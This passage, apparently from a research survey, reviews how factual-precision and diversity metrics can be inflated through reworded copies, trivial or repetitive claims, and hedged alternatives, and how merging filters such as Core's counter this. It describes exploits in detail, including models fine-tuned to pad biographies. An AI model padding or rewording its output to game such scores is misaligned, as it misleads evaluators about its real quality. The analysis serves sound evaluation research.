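A related problem arises when test questions leak into a model's training data. Developers search for leaked copies and remove them, but they can miss reworded ones. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword questions from several benchmarks while keeping their content. Llama 2 13B scored 54.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 85.9% after training on reworded versions of the test's questions and answer options.

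They then compared three ways of finding the copies. The first looks for ten consecutive words in common. The second compares embeddings and flags pairs above a fixed similarity. The third uses embeddings to retrieve the closest candidates for each test question, then asks GPT-4 whether a candidate rephrases it. The test had 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random pairs. Each figure below is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged pairs that were rephrasings and the share of rephrasings that the method flagged.

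| Method | Algebra | Sociology | US history | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.938 |
| Retrieval, then judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.995 |

The zeros are less surprising than they look, because the rewording procedure discarded versions that an overlap check still caught. Embeddings did slightly better than the judge on algebra and sociology but clearly worse on history. The judge's larger advantage was consistency. It still scored 0.95 or above when the rephrased questions were in Chinese, while the same encoder scored 0.179, 0.020 and 0 on the three subjects. A multilingual encoder handled the Chinese versions well but missed nearly all the English rewordings of the history questions.

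Yang and colleagues report that on the MMLU questions the judge, unlike the other methods, flagged none of the random pairs. Its scores therefore imply that it missed about 6 to 12 of every 100 English rephrasings, depending on the subject. But random pairs are easy to tell apart, so flagging none of them is little evidence of how the judge would treat two claims that differ only in a date.

Leaked questions and copies within one response both keep their content and change their wording, but the copies in a response are easier to catch in two ways. A response usually has few enough claims for a judge to compare every pair. A leak check may have to search 500,000 training items, and the judge never sees a copy that the retrieval step misses. Each copy in a response must also be worded differently enough from all the others to go undetected, whereas a rephrased question only has to differ from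 its original. On the other hand, a benchmark question often runs to several sentences and includes names and numbers, which give a detector much more to match than a six-word claim does.

Detecting leaked test questions and counting distinct claims also require different standards of sameness. In GSM-8K, a set of school maths questions, Yang and colleagues found a training problem that matched a test problem except for its names and numbers, and they leave open whether that should count as a leak. In a list of claims, changing a number produces a different claim, so a judge prompt written for leaked questions could cause distinct claims to be merged.

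Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) report in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* that adaptive rewriting can get benchmark questions past a judge too.

### Where to put the threshold

The table below applies three embedding thresholds to the same six pairs. The similarities are invented, but the pairs are of the kinds described above.

| Pair | Same content? | Similarity | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 |
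|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Curie was born in Warsaw" / "Curie was born in the city of Warsaw" | yes | 0.96 | merged | merged | merged |
| "Curie was born in 1867" / "Curie was born in 1876" | no | 0.93 | false merge | false merge | false merge |
| "Curie was born in Warsaw" / "Warsaw was Curie's birthplace" | yes | 0.88 | merged | merged | missed merge |
| "Curie won the physics prize" / "Curie won the chemistry prize" | no | 0.84 | false merge | false merge | separate |
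| "Curie studied in Paris" / "Curie taught in Paris" | no | 0.78 | false merge | separate | separate |
| "Curie was born in Warsaw" / "It was in Warsaw that Curie first saw daylight" | yes | 0.71 | merged | missed merge | missed merge |

The lowest threshold produces three false merges and no missed ones. A threshold of 0.80 produces two false merges and one missed merge, and 0.90 produces one false merge and two missed ones. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would remove the last false merge, but two of the three copies would still count as new units. No threshold sorts all six pairs correctly, because the two sentences with different birth years are more similar to each other than the sentences in two of the true-copy pairs are.

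Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Sentence Smith*. They took a sentence and its paraphrase, then changed the meaning of one but kept its structure, so that "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". If an encoder places the altered sentence closer to the original than the paraphrase is, no threshold can merge the paraphrase with the original and keep the altered sentence separate. The test's difficulty depends on the paraphrases. Word overlap between paraphrases averages 0.9 in PAWS and 0.4 in a set written by ChatGPT, which Li and colleagues used for their harder version.

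The best threshold also varies with the subject. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 worked for algebra questions but missed rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many algebra questions that were merely on the same topic. A threshold tuned on biographies may miss more copies in another domain.

Judges have no visible threshold, but an evaluator can make them stricter by using two and requiring both to agree. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) does this to select paraphrases, keeping one only if GPT-4.1-mini and a second model both label it equivalent. This rule is suitable for building a clean set of paraphrases, but using it for merging would help the scored party because more copies would be counted as distinct. Suppose each judge misses 8% of copies and wrongly merges 5% of different pairs, and their errors are independent. Requiring agreement raises the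 miss rate to about 15%. Merging whenever either judge labels a pair equivalent lowers the miss rate to 0.6% but raises the false-merge rate to nearly 10%.

### Current encoders and entailment models

BERT and the GPT-4 of 2023 are far behind the models available to evaluators in 2026, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Even in 2024, results were poor on varied material. In *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a benchmark that covers ten kinds of sentence pairs, the best prompt for a language model had an average error of 20.9%. In some cases, every prompt tried with Llama 3 gave the wrong answer when the only change was putting a verb into the passive.

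El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, running ten language models and 26 encoders on the same tasks. Four of the tasks involve judging pairs: duplicate questions, paraphrased tweets, legal matching and entailment. The best encoder averaged 87.1 out of 100. The best language model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 86.3, while the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83.2 and the others scored between 78.0 and 83.7. The scores combine accuracy with average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pairs, so they are not error rates. The encoders had an advantage that a real evaluator lacks, because El Assadi and colleagues chose each encoder's threshold using the test pairs themselves. Still, the comparison gives no sign that replacing a good encoder with a language model would by itself solve the merging problem.

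Encoders still perform unevenly across kinds of sentence pairs. *Gemini Embedding* (2025) reports 96.62 on Opusparcus, a set of paraphrases, and 59.99 on PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS. *PTEB* (2025) used language models to paraphrase the texts in 20 embedding tests, and the encoders' average score fell on 18. The paper suggests that some encoders rely on shared words as a shortcut. Someone writing reworded copies would exploit that weakness, though a drop in a test score does not show how many merges an encoder would miss.

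The choice between embeddings and entailment for merging sentences can affect a count more than the quality of either method. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) compared four models' answers with reference summaries. Cosine similarity exceeded 99% for every model, but an entailment classifier found entailment in only 3.4% to 9.0% of the answers and labelled most of the rest neutral. A similarity rule with a threshold of 0.9 would presumably merge almost every answer with its reference, while an entailment rule would merge very few. The answers were not copies of the summaries, so neither figure is an error rate. The similarity may also be this high because the encoder gives high scores to any two texts on the same topic.

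Entailment models can also be too lenient. In *VWEN* (2026), a study of Vietnamese paraphrasing, some models asked to reword a question returned a statement instead. The entailment model classified 60% to 68% of those statements as equivalent to the question, with entailment in both directions. Lists of factual claims contain few questions, but the finding matters for evaluators who want to use the same classifier on other text, such as prompts.

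### Current judges

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) includes the most relevant recent test of a judge, though a small one. The paper split peer reviews of scientific papers into single claims and used GPT-5-mini to decide whether two claims were equivalent. On 150 pairs, the model agreed with a human 89.3% of the time, and agreement varied from 84% to 94% depending on where the claims came from. The 16 disagreements may include both distinct claims judged equivalent and equivalent claims judged distinct.

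Even if all 16 were missed merges, paraphrasing without knowing which rewordings the judge misses would raise the count little. If the judge misses 10.7% of copies, its errors are independent, and the program compares each new copy with one representative of each group, thirty copies of a claim add about one extra unit on average. A writer who finds a style of rewording that the judge consistently misses will add more.

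The largest judge models rarely reject ordinary rewordings. *Brittlebench* (2026) used GPT-5 to check whether altered benchmark questions had kept their meaning. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators 94% of the time and rejected five of 2,400 items. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 compared reasoning traces (the steps a model writes before answering) with paraphrased versions. It rated the two as equivalent in 98% of cases in science, 93% in maths and 92% in logic. Some of the rejected paraphrases may have changed the reasoning, so the rate of missed matches was at most 2% to 8%. Both studies used paraphrases meant to preserve meaning and did not select the ones that the judge got wrong.

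Evaluators turn to smaller judges to save money, but these may miss more rewordings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to compare answers, after checking it against a 235-billion-parameter one. Their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average, but where they disagreed, the small model was usually stricter and tended to reject less obvious rewordings of a correct answer. In a program that counts distinct units, those rejections are missed merges, and they involve the rewordings that someone trying to raise their score would have most reason to write.

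The instructions given to a judge matter as much as its size. *FactCorrector* (2026) tells its judge to answer "No" if one statement adds or removes critical information, and a worked example treats "She bought a red car yesterday" and "She bought a car yesterday" as different. This rule is sensible for checking whether a correction matches a reference, but in a merging step it would let a writer raise the count by repeating a claim with one added adjective.

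## Tests of merging on whole sets of outputs

A merging program can judge most pairs correctly and still give the wrong count. Ten outputs make 45 pairs. If nine outputs differ in content and the tenth repeats one of them, only one pair is a match. A program that never merges anything is right about the other 44 pairs, so its pair accuracy is 98%, but it misses the only repeat and counts ten distinct outputs instead of nine.

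Random errors add up too. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, and a test that is right on 98% of pairs, with independent errors, gets all 45 right 40% of the time. A single false match can lower the count by one if all ten outputs differ. If all ten are copies of one another, a single missed match changes nothing when the program merges all outputs connected by a chain of matches, but it can add a group when the program compares each output with one representative of each group.

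Several studies have tested merging on whole sets of outputs. They all use ordinary text, either answers sampled from models or rewrites that were not selected for their ability to avoid being merged. Their error rates may not hold for text that the party being scored writes specifically to avoid merging.

### Groupings compared with a person's

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* makes the most direct comparison. "Semantic alphabet size" is the number of different meanings a model's answers to a question could have. GPT-4-turbo wrote short questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and a person checked them, keeping 131. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. For some questions, all 100 answers meant the same thing, although other correct answers existed.

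The paper scored each merging method against the person's groups with three measures. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that the method and the person both grouped together or both kept apart. The Fowlkes–Mallows index (FMI) leaves out pairs that both kept apart. It is the geometric mean of the share of the method's matched pairs that the person also matched and the share of the person's matched pairs that the method also matched. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much can be learned about one grouping from the other, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

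None of these measures compares the number of groups. Suppose a person judges that 100 answers all mean the same, but a program separates ten of them from the rest. If the program puts those ten in one group, it agrees with the person on 82% of pairs and counts two meanings, whereas if it puts each of the ten in its own group, it agrees on 81% of pairs and counts eleven.

The table gives the main results. The embedding rows use DBSCAN. Its radius is the largest cosine distance at which two answers count as neighbours, so a radius of 0.05 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.95.

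| Method | Several meanings: FMI | NMI | Pairwise agreement | One meaning: FMI | NMI | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Entailment, small classifier | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
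| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

On questions with several meanings, both entailment methods and the tightest embedding rule perform about equally well. Embeddings get much worse as the radius grows. Even when answers must have a similarity of 0.85 to be merged, the resulting groups have little relation to the person's groups, probably because short answers to the same question are close together even when they name different things. HDBSCAN, a variant that needs no fixed radius, also did poorly, with pairwise agreement of 0.69.

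The results for questions with one meaning are a poor guide to how often a method misses copies. When every answer means the same, the only possible error is a missed merge, so the figures would mean that GPT-4o-mini wrongly separated 20% of pairs and the small classifier 11%. But with one true group, a wider radius can only bring more answers together, so agreement should rise. Instead, NMI falls from 0.65 to 0.25, and pairwise agreement is lower at the widest radius than at the tightest. Either some of these questions had more than one meaning or the scoring was unusual.

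The paper's main proposal creates another opening for inflation. A sample of ten answers may not contain every meaning the model could produce, so the paper corrects the distinct count upwards, using a method that ecologists use to estimate unseen species. If n answers form k groups, and f of those groups contain only one answer, the corrected count is

kn / (n − f).

The formula gives a higher estimate when there are many one-off answers, because they suggest that many more are still unseen. But missed merges also produce one-off answers. If ten answers all mean the same thing and the merging step joins eight of them but leaves two separate, there are three groups and the formula gives 3.75. If it joins only two and leaves eight separate, there are nine groups and the formula gives 45. The version the paper recommends takes the larger of this number and a second estimate based on entailment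 probabilities, so it would be no lower. The paper treats the groups as given when it tests these formulas, and acknowledges that a high rate of missed merges could raise the final estimate.

### The error in a set of ten

NoveltyBench uses the plain distinct count. Its classifier decides whether two outputs are functionally equivalent, meaning that the second gives a user nothing new. Zhang and colleagues first tried standard measures of word overlap and a measure based on embeddings, but these diverged from human judgment. They then labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs themselves, trained the classifier on 1,000 and tested it on the other 100. It classified 79 of those correctly, with an F1 score of 0.811.

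With only 100 test pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 86%. If F1 refers to finding equivalent pairs, the two scores imply that the classifier correctly matched 45 pairs, correctly separated 34 and got 21 wrong. The paper does not divide the 21 errors into missed and false merges. If they were split evenly, the classifier would miss about 19% of equivalent pairs and wrongly merge about 24% of different ones.

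Those error rates would badly distort the count for a set of ten outputs. If errors are independent and the program compares each new output with one member of each group, as NoveltyBench does, ten copies of one answer would form two groups on average, with only a 15% chance of the correct count of one. Under the same assumptions, ten different answers would form about five groups instead of ten.

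This calculation is too pessimistic for the benchmark's own outputs. The published averages, 1.76 distinct outputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.74 for Llama 3.2 1B, both lie outside the range it allows. The classifier must make fewer errors on these outputs than on the test pairs, or its errors must cluster on certain prompts. One likely reason is that independent samples from one model often have nearly the same wording, which makes copies easy to recognise. Rewording the copies would remove that advantage.

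A model could benefit from only a few missed merges. Twelve of the 20 models in the paper average fewer than three distinct outputs in ten. GPT-4o ranks ninth, at 2.88. One more missed merge per set would raise it to 3.88 and fifth place, although a user would gain nothing from the extra output.

### Scores that rise after a paraphrase

*GENIE* (2026) tests whether rewording changes a score. It took 100 stories written by language models and had a model paraphrase each one three times, keeping the content. It also had a model edit the stories to change one feature at a time, such as the plot or the setting, while keeping the rest as far as possible. It then recorded how much each kind of change moved six measures of novelty, diversity or creativity, each of which compared the story with 3,404 others.

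Each figure below is an effect size, the average change in a score divided by the spread of the scores. A good measure of content should have an effect size near zero in the paraphrase column and well above zero in the others.

| Measure | Paraphrase | New plot | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE's own score | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| NoveltyBench's classifier | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
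| Compression ratio | 1.25 | 0.01 | 1.08 |
| Creativity Index | 1.29 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| LitBench | −0.94 | −0.33 | −0.48 |

The result for NoveltyBench's classifier is the most relevant, because Zhang and colleagues trained it to ignore this sort of variation. Yet a paraphrase raised a story's novelty more than a new plot did. The stories were longer than most of the outputs the classifier was trained on, and the experiment measured novelty against other models' stories instead of counting groups in a set of ten outputs. It therefore shows that the classifier's pairwise judgments are affected by wording, but not how much a distinct count would rise.

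Creativity Index looks for phrases that also appear in a reference collection, and the compression ratio measures how much a file-compression program can shrink text by exploiting repeated strings. Rewording removes shared phrases, so both measures change sharply. LitBench predicts which story readers would prefer, and its scores fell after every kind of edit. The edited stories were sometimes forced, and *GENIE* attributes the fall to lower quality. A party scored by LitBench would lower its score by paraphrasing this way.

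*GENIE* also tested whether scores before and after paraphrasing were close enough to count as equivalent. Its own score, embedding distance and the compression ratio passed, while the other three measures failed. The compression ratio's pass seems odd, given its effect size of 1.25. Presumably the change was large relative to the spread of the scores but small in absolute terms, since one story makes little difference to how well thousands of them compress. Passing this test does not mean that a measure ranks a paraphrase below a story with new content, since embedding distance passed even though it rose about twice as much after a paraphrase as after a change of plot.

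GENIE's own score holds steady because it compares answers to questions about the stories rather than the stories' sentences. A language model writes questions about the prompt, such as where the story takes place, and another model answers them for each story. A judge then rates how similar the answers are. Two wordings of the same event should give the same answer, so the wording has less influence on the score. However, the paraphrases were not selected to fool this procedure, and the experiment covered only stories. On 3,000 pairs of answers, human raters agreed only moderately about similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

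### Judges, embeddings and shared phrases

An evaluator might try to catch inflated scores by using several kinds of metric at once. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, used three kinds on the same task: a language-model judge, embedding distance, and overlap in sequences of five to twelve words (n-grams). They compared six ways of getting varied outputs from three models on four sets of prompts, for 12 combinations of model and prompt set. Their own method finds a group of system prompts that make a model respond differently, then picks one at random for each response.

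The new method is more diverse than ordinary sampling in all 12 combinations by embedding distance and in 11 by the judge's scores. The n-gram scores generally point the same way. Chen and colleagues also tested verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers at once, with their probabilities. On novel, poetry and speech writing with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the metrics disagree sharply about this method. Embedding distance puts verbalized sampling above the new method, but the judge gives it 1.52 out of 5 for diversity, against 3.95 for the new method and 1.53 for ordinary sampling. The verbalized sampling outputs were also very poor, with an average quality of 1.13 out of 5, so the embeddings may have registered differences between texts that had little content to compare.

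The metrics also disagree about multi-turn sampling, where the model sees its earlier answers and has to give a different one. With Llama 3.1 8B on NoveltyBench prompts, the judge scores multi-turn sampling at 4.38 for diversity and the new method at 3.36, but embedding distance ranks the new method first. The choice of metric can therefore change how methods rank even when scores are averaged over about a hundred prompts. Averaging partly smooths out errors on individual prompts, so those errors matter more when an evaluator scores a single response.

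The n-gram scores also cluster near their maximum, so a reworded copy will look distinct, as nearly all texts do. For novelty relative to ordinary samples, three of the six methods score close to 1 in most combinations, although the judge gives them clearly different averages (2.94, 3.34 and 3.67). In a separate check on the writing prompts, Chen and colleagues compared 1,225 pairs of system prompts by how many phrases their outputs shared, and the scores ranged only from 0.898 to 0.965.

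The judge's diversity scores may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues had five judge models score the same 95 sets of ten responses, and concluded that diversity was the least reliable of the three qualities the judges rated. Disagreement between metrics can help identify sets of outputs that need closer inspection, but it doesn't show which metric is wrong.

### The same pair can need different verdicts

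Some disagreement over whether to merge two outputs arises because evaluators are counting different things. Two solutions to a maths problem that reach the same answer by different methods are copies if the evaluator is counting answers, but separate units if it is counting methods. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide prompts into eight types and state which differences matter for each. A different country counts for "Name one Spanish-speaking country", a different creative element for a riddle, and a different view for a request for advice. No variation counts for a question with one correct answer.

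They checked this scheme with 22 people and 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses covering seven of the types. Half of the people judged, without further guidance, whether a user would find the responses meaningfully different. NoveltyBench's classifier had a correlation of 0.60 with the majority verdict, and embedding distance had 0.78. Language-model judges given the definition for the prompt's type reached 0.90 to 0.94.

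The classifier did worst on prompts with several correct answers, where its correlation was 0.13, compared with 0.82 for embeddings and 1.00 for all three judges. This is surprising because the classifier was built for NoveltyBench, which includes such prompts. But each prompt type had only 15 pairs, so the exact figure means little. The judges also had an advantage because Jain and colleagues told them the correct type for each prompt. For creative writing, where people agreed with each other on only 74% of verdicts, the judges' correlations fell to 0.67–0.87. An evaluator can state the purpose in the instructions, but people may still disagree about what counts as a new story.

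Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that takes the question along with each answer and judges whether two answers give the same fact in response. Llama 3.1 8B answered each training question several times, and another model marked each answer right or wrong. Training pulled pairs of correct answers together and pushed correct and incorrect ones apart. The encoder learned to ignore differences in length and phrasing that cause entailment models to miss matches. Those models had given a full sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris" and the bare answer "Paris" an average similarity of only 0.27.

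Putting this encoder into existing methods for detecting wrong answers improved results in 120 of 126 settings. The best version ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 76% of the time, compared with 68% for the strongest earlier method. This is good evidence that the pairwise comparison was limiting those methods, though Hoche and colleagues measured error detection, not the accuracy of a count.

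The same training would make the encoder unsuitable for NoveltyBench, because it treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent. "Peru" and "Chile" would count as the same answer to "Name one Spanish-speaking country". The training could also distort a count of supported facts. "Warsaw" and "Warsaw, then part of the Russian Empire" give the same answer to where Curie was born, so the encoder should merge them. Merging them would remove the repeated birthplace but also discard a new fact about the city, unless the program splits the longer answer first.

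## A controlled attack on factual precision scores

*Core*, published in 2025, reports a direct test of the attack. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University trained models to write trivial or repetitive biographies, ran the texts through complete scoring pipelines and recorded how much the scores rose. They also built a filter to prevent the rise and tested it on the same texts.

In the paper's opening example, a language model's ordinary biography of the footballer Adil Rami scored 81.5% on FActScore. Another prompt asked for something "tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about him, repeated in paraphrase. The output called him a professional football player, part of a football squad and a player in a football league, and it scored 100%.

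### Training models on trivial and repetitive text

In the main experiment, the researchers wanted an ordinary request for a biography to produce this kind of text. They started by writing examples by hand in two styles. The trivial style, which they label INFO, consists of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "Song Kang has a name" and "Song Kang won't live forever". The repetitive style, REP, restates one easy fact over and over. One example has twenty sentences saying that Emmett Skilton comes from New Zealand, including "Emmett Skilton was born in NZ" and "Emmett Skilton's natal place is New Zealand".

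The trivial and repetitive styles overlap because the instructions for both allow paraphrased repetition. The trivial example for Kalki Koechlin begins by calling her a person that exists and later adds "As a person, Kalki Koechlin exists". The researchers also say the repetitive style lists alternatives for uncertain facts, but none of the five examples they print does this.

The researchers drew 1,024 people with Wikipedia pages evenly from 16 groups, which combined four levels of prominence with four sets of regions, and kept 112 people for testing. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, generated five texts per person by imitating the examples. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral itself and the much smaller GPT-2 on these texts using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At test time, both models received FActScore's usual biography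 request, which didn't mention triviality or repetition.

The models learned by imitation, with no score used in training. The experiment therefore measures how much each style affects the score, but does not show whether a model trained to maximise the score would learn either style.

### Scores without the filter

On FActScore, Mistral's normal biographies scored 54.0%, its trivial ones 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%. The researchers repeated the test with other subjects and metrics, including a variant of FActScore that divides text into smaller claims. The variant uses a method from *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, by Wanner, Ebner and colleagues. That paper had found that FActScore is sensitive to how a program divides text into claims. The table gives all scores as percentages.

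| Subject and metric | Mistral, normal | Mistral, trivial | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, trivial | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 35.4 |
| Biographies, FActScore with smaller claims | 53.9 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 40.5 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 | 84.8 | 80.6 | 70.3 | 36.0 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 | 88.7 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 72.7 |
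| Places, FActScore | 79.9 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 75.8 | 80.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 49.5 | 39.5 |
| Places, VeriScore | 78.7 | 67.4 | 78.9 | – | – |

Splitting text into smaller claims did not reduce the gain from repetition, which was 24 points with either splitting method. The gain is smaller where normal text already scores well. Under FActScore or SAFE, repetition adds 19 to 24 points on biographies but only four to six on the other subjects. The formula for an added claim predicts this, since a claim raises precision only if it is more likely to be true than the claims around it.

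VeriScore is an exception, since trivial text lowered its score by 11 points and repetition barely changed it. Its extractor takes only claims that can be checked against evidence, so it probably discards much of the trivial text. However, this was a single test on a subject where FActScore also had little room to rise.

GPT-2 did about as well as Mistral with trivial biographies, but its repetitive ones scored only 35.4%. The researchers suggest that a model needs some knowledge of a topic before it can gain by repeating facts about it. This is plausible because if a model repeats one fact per person, the copies are all true or all false, and its average score is roughly the share of people for whom it got that fact right. Repetition may still have helped GPT-2, since there is no score for its ordinary biographies to compare with. On places, GPT-2 did better with repetition than with trivia,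 perhaps because a place's name often reveals what it is. Lack of knowledge is a weak safeguard, since even a model as small as Mistral-7B knew enough for the attack to work.

Mistral also extracted and verified the claims in these runs. The researchers chose it because its scores for the original FActScore biographies correlated at 0.95 with those from GPT-3.5 Turbo. That check used ordinary biographies, so it is weaker evidence of how well Mistral judges the kind of odd sentences it had learned to write.

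### How the filter chooses claims

The filter sits between extraction and verification. It looks at all the claims from a response together and passes on a subset, and only that subset counts towards the score. Each claim i has a weight w_i, and a variable x_i that is 1 if the filter keeps the claim and 0 if it drops it. The filter solves an integer program, a kind of optimisation problem in which the variables must be whole numbers:

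maximise Σ w_i · x_i

subject to

- x_i + x_j ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i;
- Σ p_i · x_i ≤ 0.

The first condition prevents the filter from keeping two claims when one entails the other. The second limits how many unfaithful claims it keeps, since extractors sometimes produce claims that the text never made. If p is the minimum share of kept claims that must be faithful, then p_i is p − 1 when the sentence a claim came from entails it, and p otherwise. With k claims kept and m of them faithful, the sum is kp − m, which is at most zero exactly when m/k ≥ p. At p = 0.8, four faithful claims contribute −0.2 each, just enough to offset the +0.8 from one unfaithful claim.

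The program considers every claim at once, so reordering a response cannot change the largest total it can reach. With equal weights, maximising that total means keeping as many claims as the entailment verdicts allow. Suppose again that a plain sentence matches nine variants of itself and the variants do not match one another. The program drops the plain sentence and keeps all nine variants, whatever the order. Greedy merging by first representative also ends with a set of claims in which no two match, so under the same verdicts it can never keep more claims than the program does. (Both statements leave the faithfulness condition aside.) An attacker therefore gains nothing by reordering claims, because the filter always keeps as many as greedy merging would in the attacker's best order.

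The researchers' illustration shows some of this generosity. A short text about Rami yields nine claims, eight of them true, for a score of 89%. The filter keeps four: that he is a professional, that he is a football player, that he is a member of a football squad, and the false claim that he is a centre-forward. The score drops to 75%. A reader would probably see only two claims in those four, a true one about his job and a false one about his position, and score the text at 50%.

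Equal weights cause another problem with a chain of claims such as the one about Michael Collins. The filter can keep any one of the four claims. If it keeps "was a pilot", whether he flew on Apollo 11 is never checked.

### Weighting claims by informativeness

To avoid this, the filter gives more weight to claims that are harder to guess. The evaluator first lists statements that are true of nearly any subject, which the researchers call bleached claims. For biographies they used nine, including "X is a person", "X breathes", "X exists" and "X is famous". The weight of a claim c is then

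w(c) = −log P(c | H),

where H is the set of bleached claims. With natural logarithms, a claim that has a 90% chance of being true of someone about whom we know only H gets a weight of 0.11, while one with a 1% chance gets 4.6. A classifier trained to output probabilities estimates P. In practice it considers each bleached claim separately, and the filter uses the lowest of the resulting weights.

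The filter also subtracts a small constant, so a claim that follows from a bleached claim gets a negative weight and the program leaves it out. (The formula printed in the appendix instead gives the negative weight to every claim that does not follow from a bleached one. This must be a mistake, because a filter built that way would discard nearly everything worth checking.) A relevance check can also reduce a claim's weight to zero.

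Informativeness weighting also changes what happens when a response covers several possibilities because the model doesn't know the answer. The researchers use a coin toss as their example. From a response that names both outcomes, the extractor produces three claims:

- the coin lands heads and tails;
- the coin lands heads;
- the coin lands tails.

The first, combined claim entails the other two, so the filter can keep either the first alone or the other two together. With equal weights it keeps the two, one of which is true, and the score is 50%. With informativeness weights, heads and tails each have a probability of one half and a weight of 0.69, for a total of 1.39. The combined claim is impossible, so its estimated probability should be close to zero. If the classifier estimates 1%, the claim's weight is 4.6, the filter keeps it alone, and the score is 0. In general, the filter keeps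 a combined claim over its parts whenever its estimated probability is less than the product of theirs, which here is 25%.

This defence works only if the extractor produces the combined claim. The extractor processes one sentence at a time, so it doesn't produce that claim if the coin lands heads in one sentence and tails in a later one. The two separate claims contradict each other, but neither entails the other, so the filter keeps both and the score is 50% again. A model unsure of a birth year could list the candidates in separate sentences and be sure of some credit.

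### Scores with the filter

The filter reverses the ranking, so every trivial or repetitive text now scores below normal text on the same subject. The table shows five of the earlier tests rerun with the filter.

| Subject and metric | Mistral, normal | Mistral, trivial | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, trivial | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 | 0.68 | 5.35 |
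| Biographies, FActScore with smaller claims | 48.3 | 43.6 | 26.0 | 2.16 | 7.32 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.3 | 29.6 | 14.5 | 0.35 | 4.37 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 71.3 | 4.23 | 1.76 | 0.0 | 0.07 |
| Places, VeriScore | 76.9 | 5.1 | 12.7 | – | – |

These drops are larger than merging copies alone could produce. If a biography only repeats one true claim, removing the copies leaves one true claim out of one, and precision stays at 100%. If the claim is false, precision stays at zero. A filter that only merged copies would therefore have left the average for purely repetitive biographies near its original 78%, but the average fell to 21.9%.

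Something else must account for most of the fall. GPT-2's trivial biographies average 0.68%, which is hard to explain unless the filter removes every claim from most of them and the program scores an empty list as zero. For repetitive text, the weighting may favour the most surprising version of the repeated fact, which is also the version most likely to be wrong. FActScore's penalty for short responses could also lower the score of a biography reduced to one or two claims. The results show that the whole filter penalises bad text heavily, but the researchers do not report separate results for merging and weighting, or how often the filter misses a merge.

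The filter lowers the score of normal text too, most of all in medicine, where the score falls from 83.4% to 71.3%. Part of the drop may be a fair correction for obvious or repeated claims. But the filter also selects for claims that are hard to guess, so filtered and unfiltered scores aren't comparable.

### Padding a biography that contains errors

A second experiment comes closer to measuring merging because it adds repetitive sentences to a fixed text. The researchers extracted the supported claims from Mistral's normal biographies and had GPT-3.5 Turbo make each one false with probability one half. GPT-4o then joined the results into prose. About half the claims in this new text should be false, and its FActScore was 47.7%, compared with 54.0% for the original biographies. The researchers then appended sentences from the models trained on trivial and repetitive text.

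| Sentences added | Trivial, no filter | Trivial, with filter | Repetitive, no filter | Repetitive, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 41.0 |
| 2 | 50.4 | 41.5 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 52.4 | 42.1 | 52.0 | 42.2 |
| 6 | 54.2 | 42.1 | 53.8 | 42.7 |
| 8 | 55.8 | 41.9 | 55.3 | 43.1 |
| 10 | 57.0 | 42.2 | 56.2 | 43.0 |

Without the filter, adding six trivial sentences or eight repetitive ones was enough to raise the corrupted biographies' scores above those of the originals, and the scores were still rising at ten sentences. With the filter, the padded biographies stayed well below the originals' score of 49.6%.

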